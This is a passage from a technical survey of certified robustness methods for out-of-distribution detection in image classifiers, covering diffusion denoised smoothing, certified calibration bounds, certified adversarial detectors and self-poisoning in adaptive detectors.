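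*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) avoids retraining by removing the noise before classification. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes this technique as adding Gaussian noise, cleaning the image with a pretrained diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise), and passing the result to the unchanged classifier. Franco and colleagues obtained L2 certificates for detecting unfamiliar images with any architecture. They report improvements of about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100, averaged over all their detection measures.

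### Certified calibration and other recent guarantees

Smoothing can also limit how badly calibrated a classifier becomes. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) starts with images whose predicted label provably stays the same within a radius R and whose top probability stays between l and u. The worst Brier score for the top label is then the average over all these images of (1 − l)² if the prediction is correct and u² if it is wrong. For example, if the top probability could fall to 0.7 for one correct prediction and rise to 0.9 for one wrong prediction, the worst score for the two is (0.09 + 0.81)/2 = 0.45.

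A wrong prediction whose confidence is certified to stay below 0.9 has an entropy of at least 0.33 nats, and a correct one whose confidence is certified to stay above 0.7 has an entropy of at most 1.27 nats with ten classes. The confidence bounds used in this certificate therefore also limit entropy, but the calibration score does not show whether any single image crosses the threshold.

Two papers from 2026 certify detectors against other threats. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* proves that its detector rejects every adversarial example within an L2 budget, but the detector also rejects some clean images. The detector therefore offers no protection against attacks that aim to cause false alarms.

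*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies a detector that keeps learning from the inputs it receives, some of which an attacker controls. Its certificates limit false alarms and the share of bad examples that the detector learns from. They held in every test, even when the attacker moved the features of unfamiliar inputs 90% of the way towards those of familiar ones. But the detection rate for unfamiliar inputs, which no certificate covered, fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.
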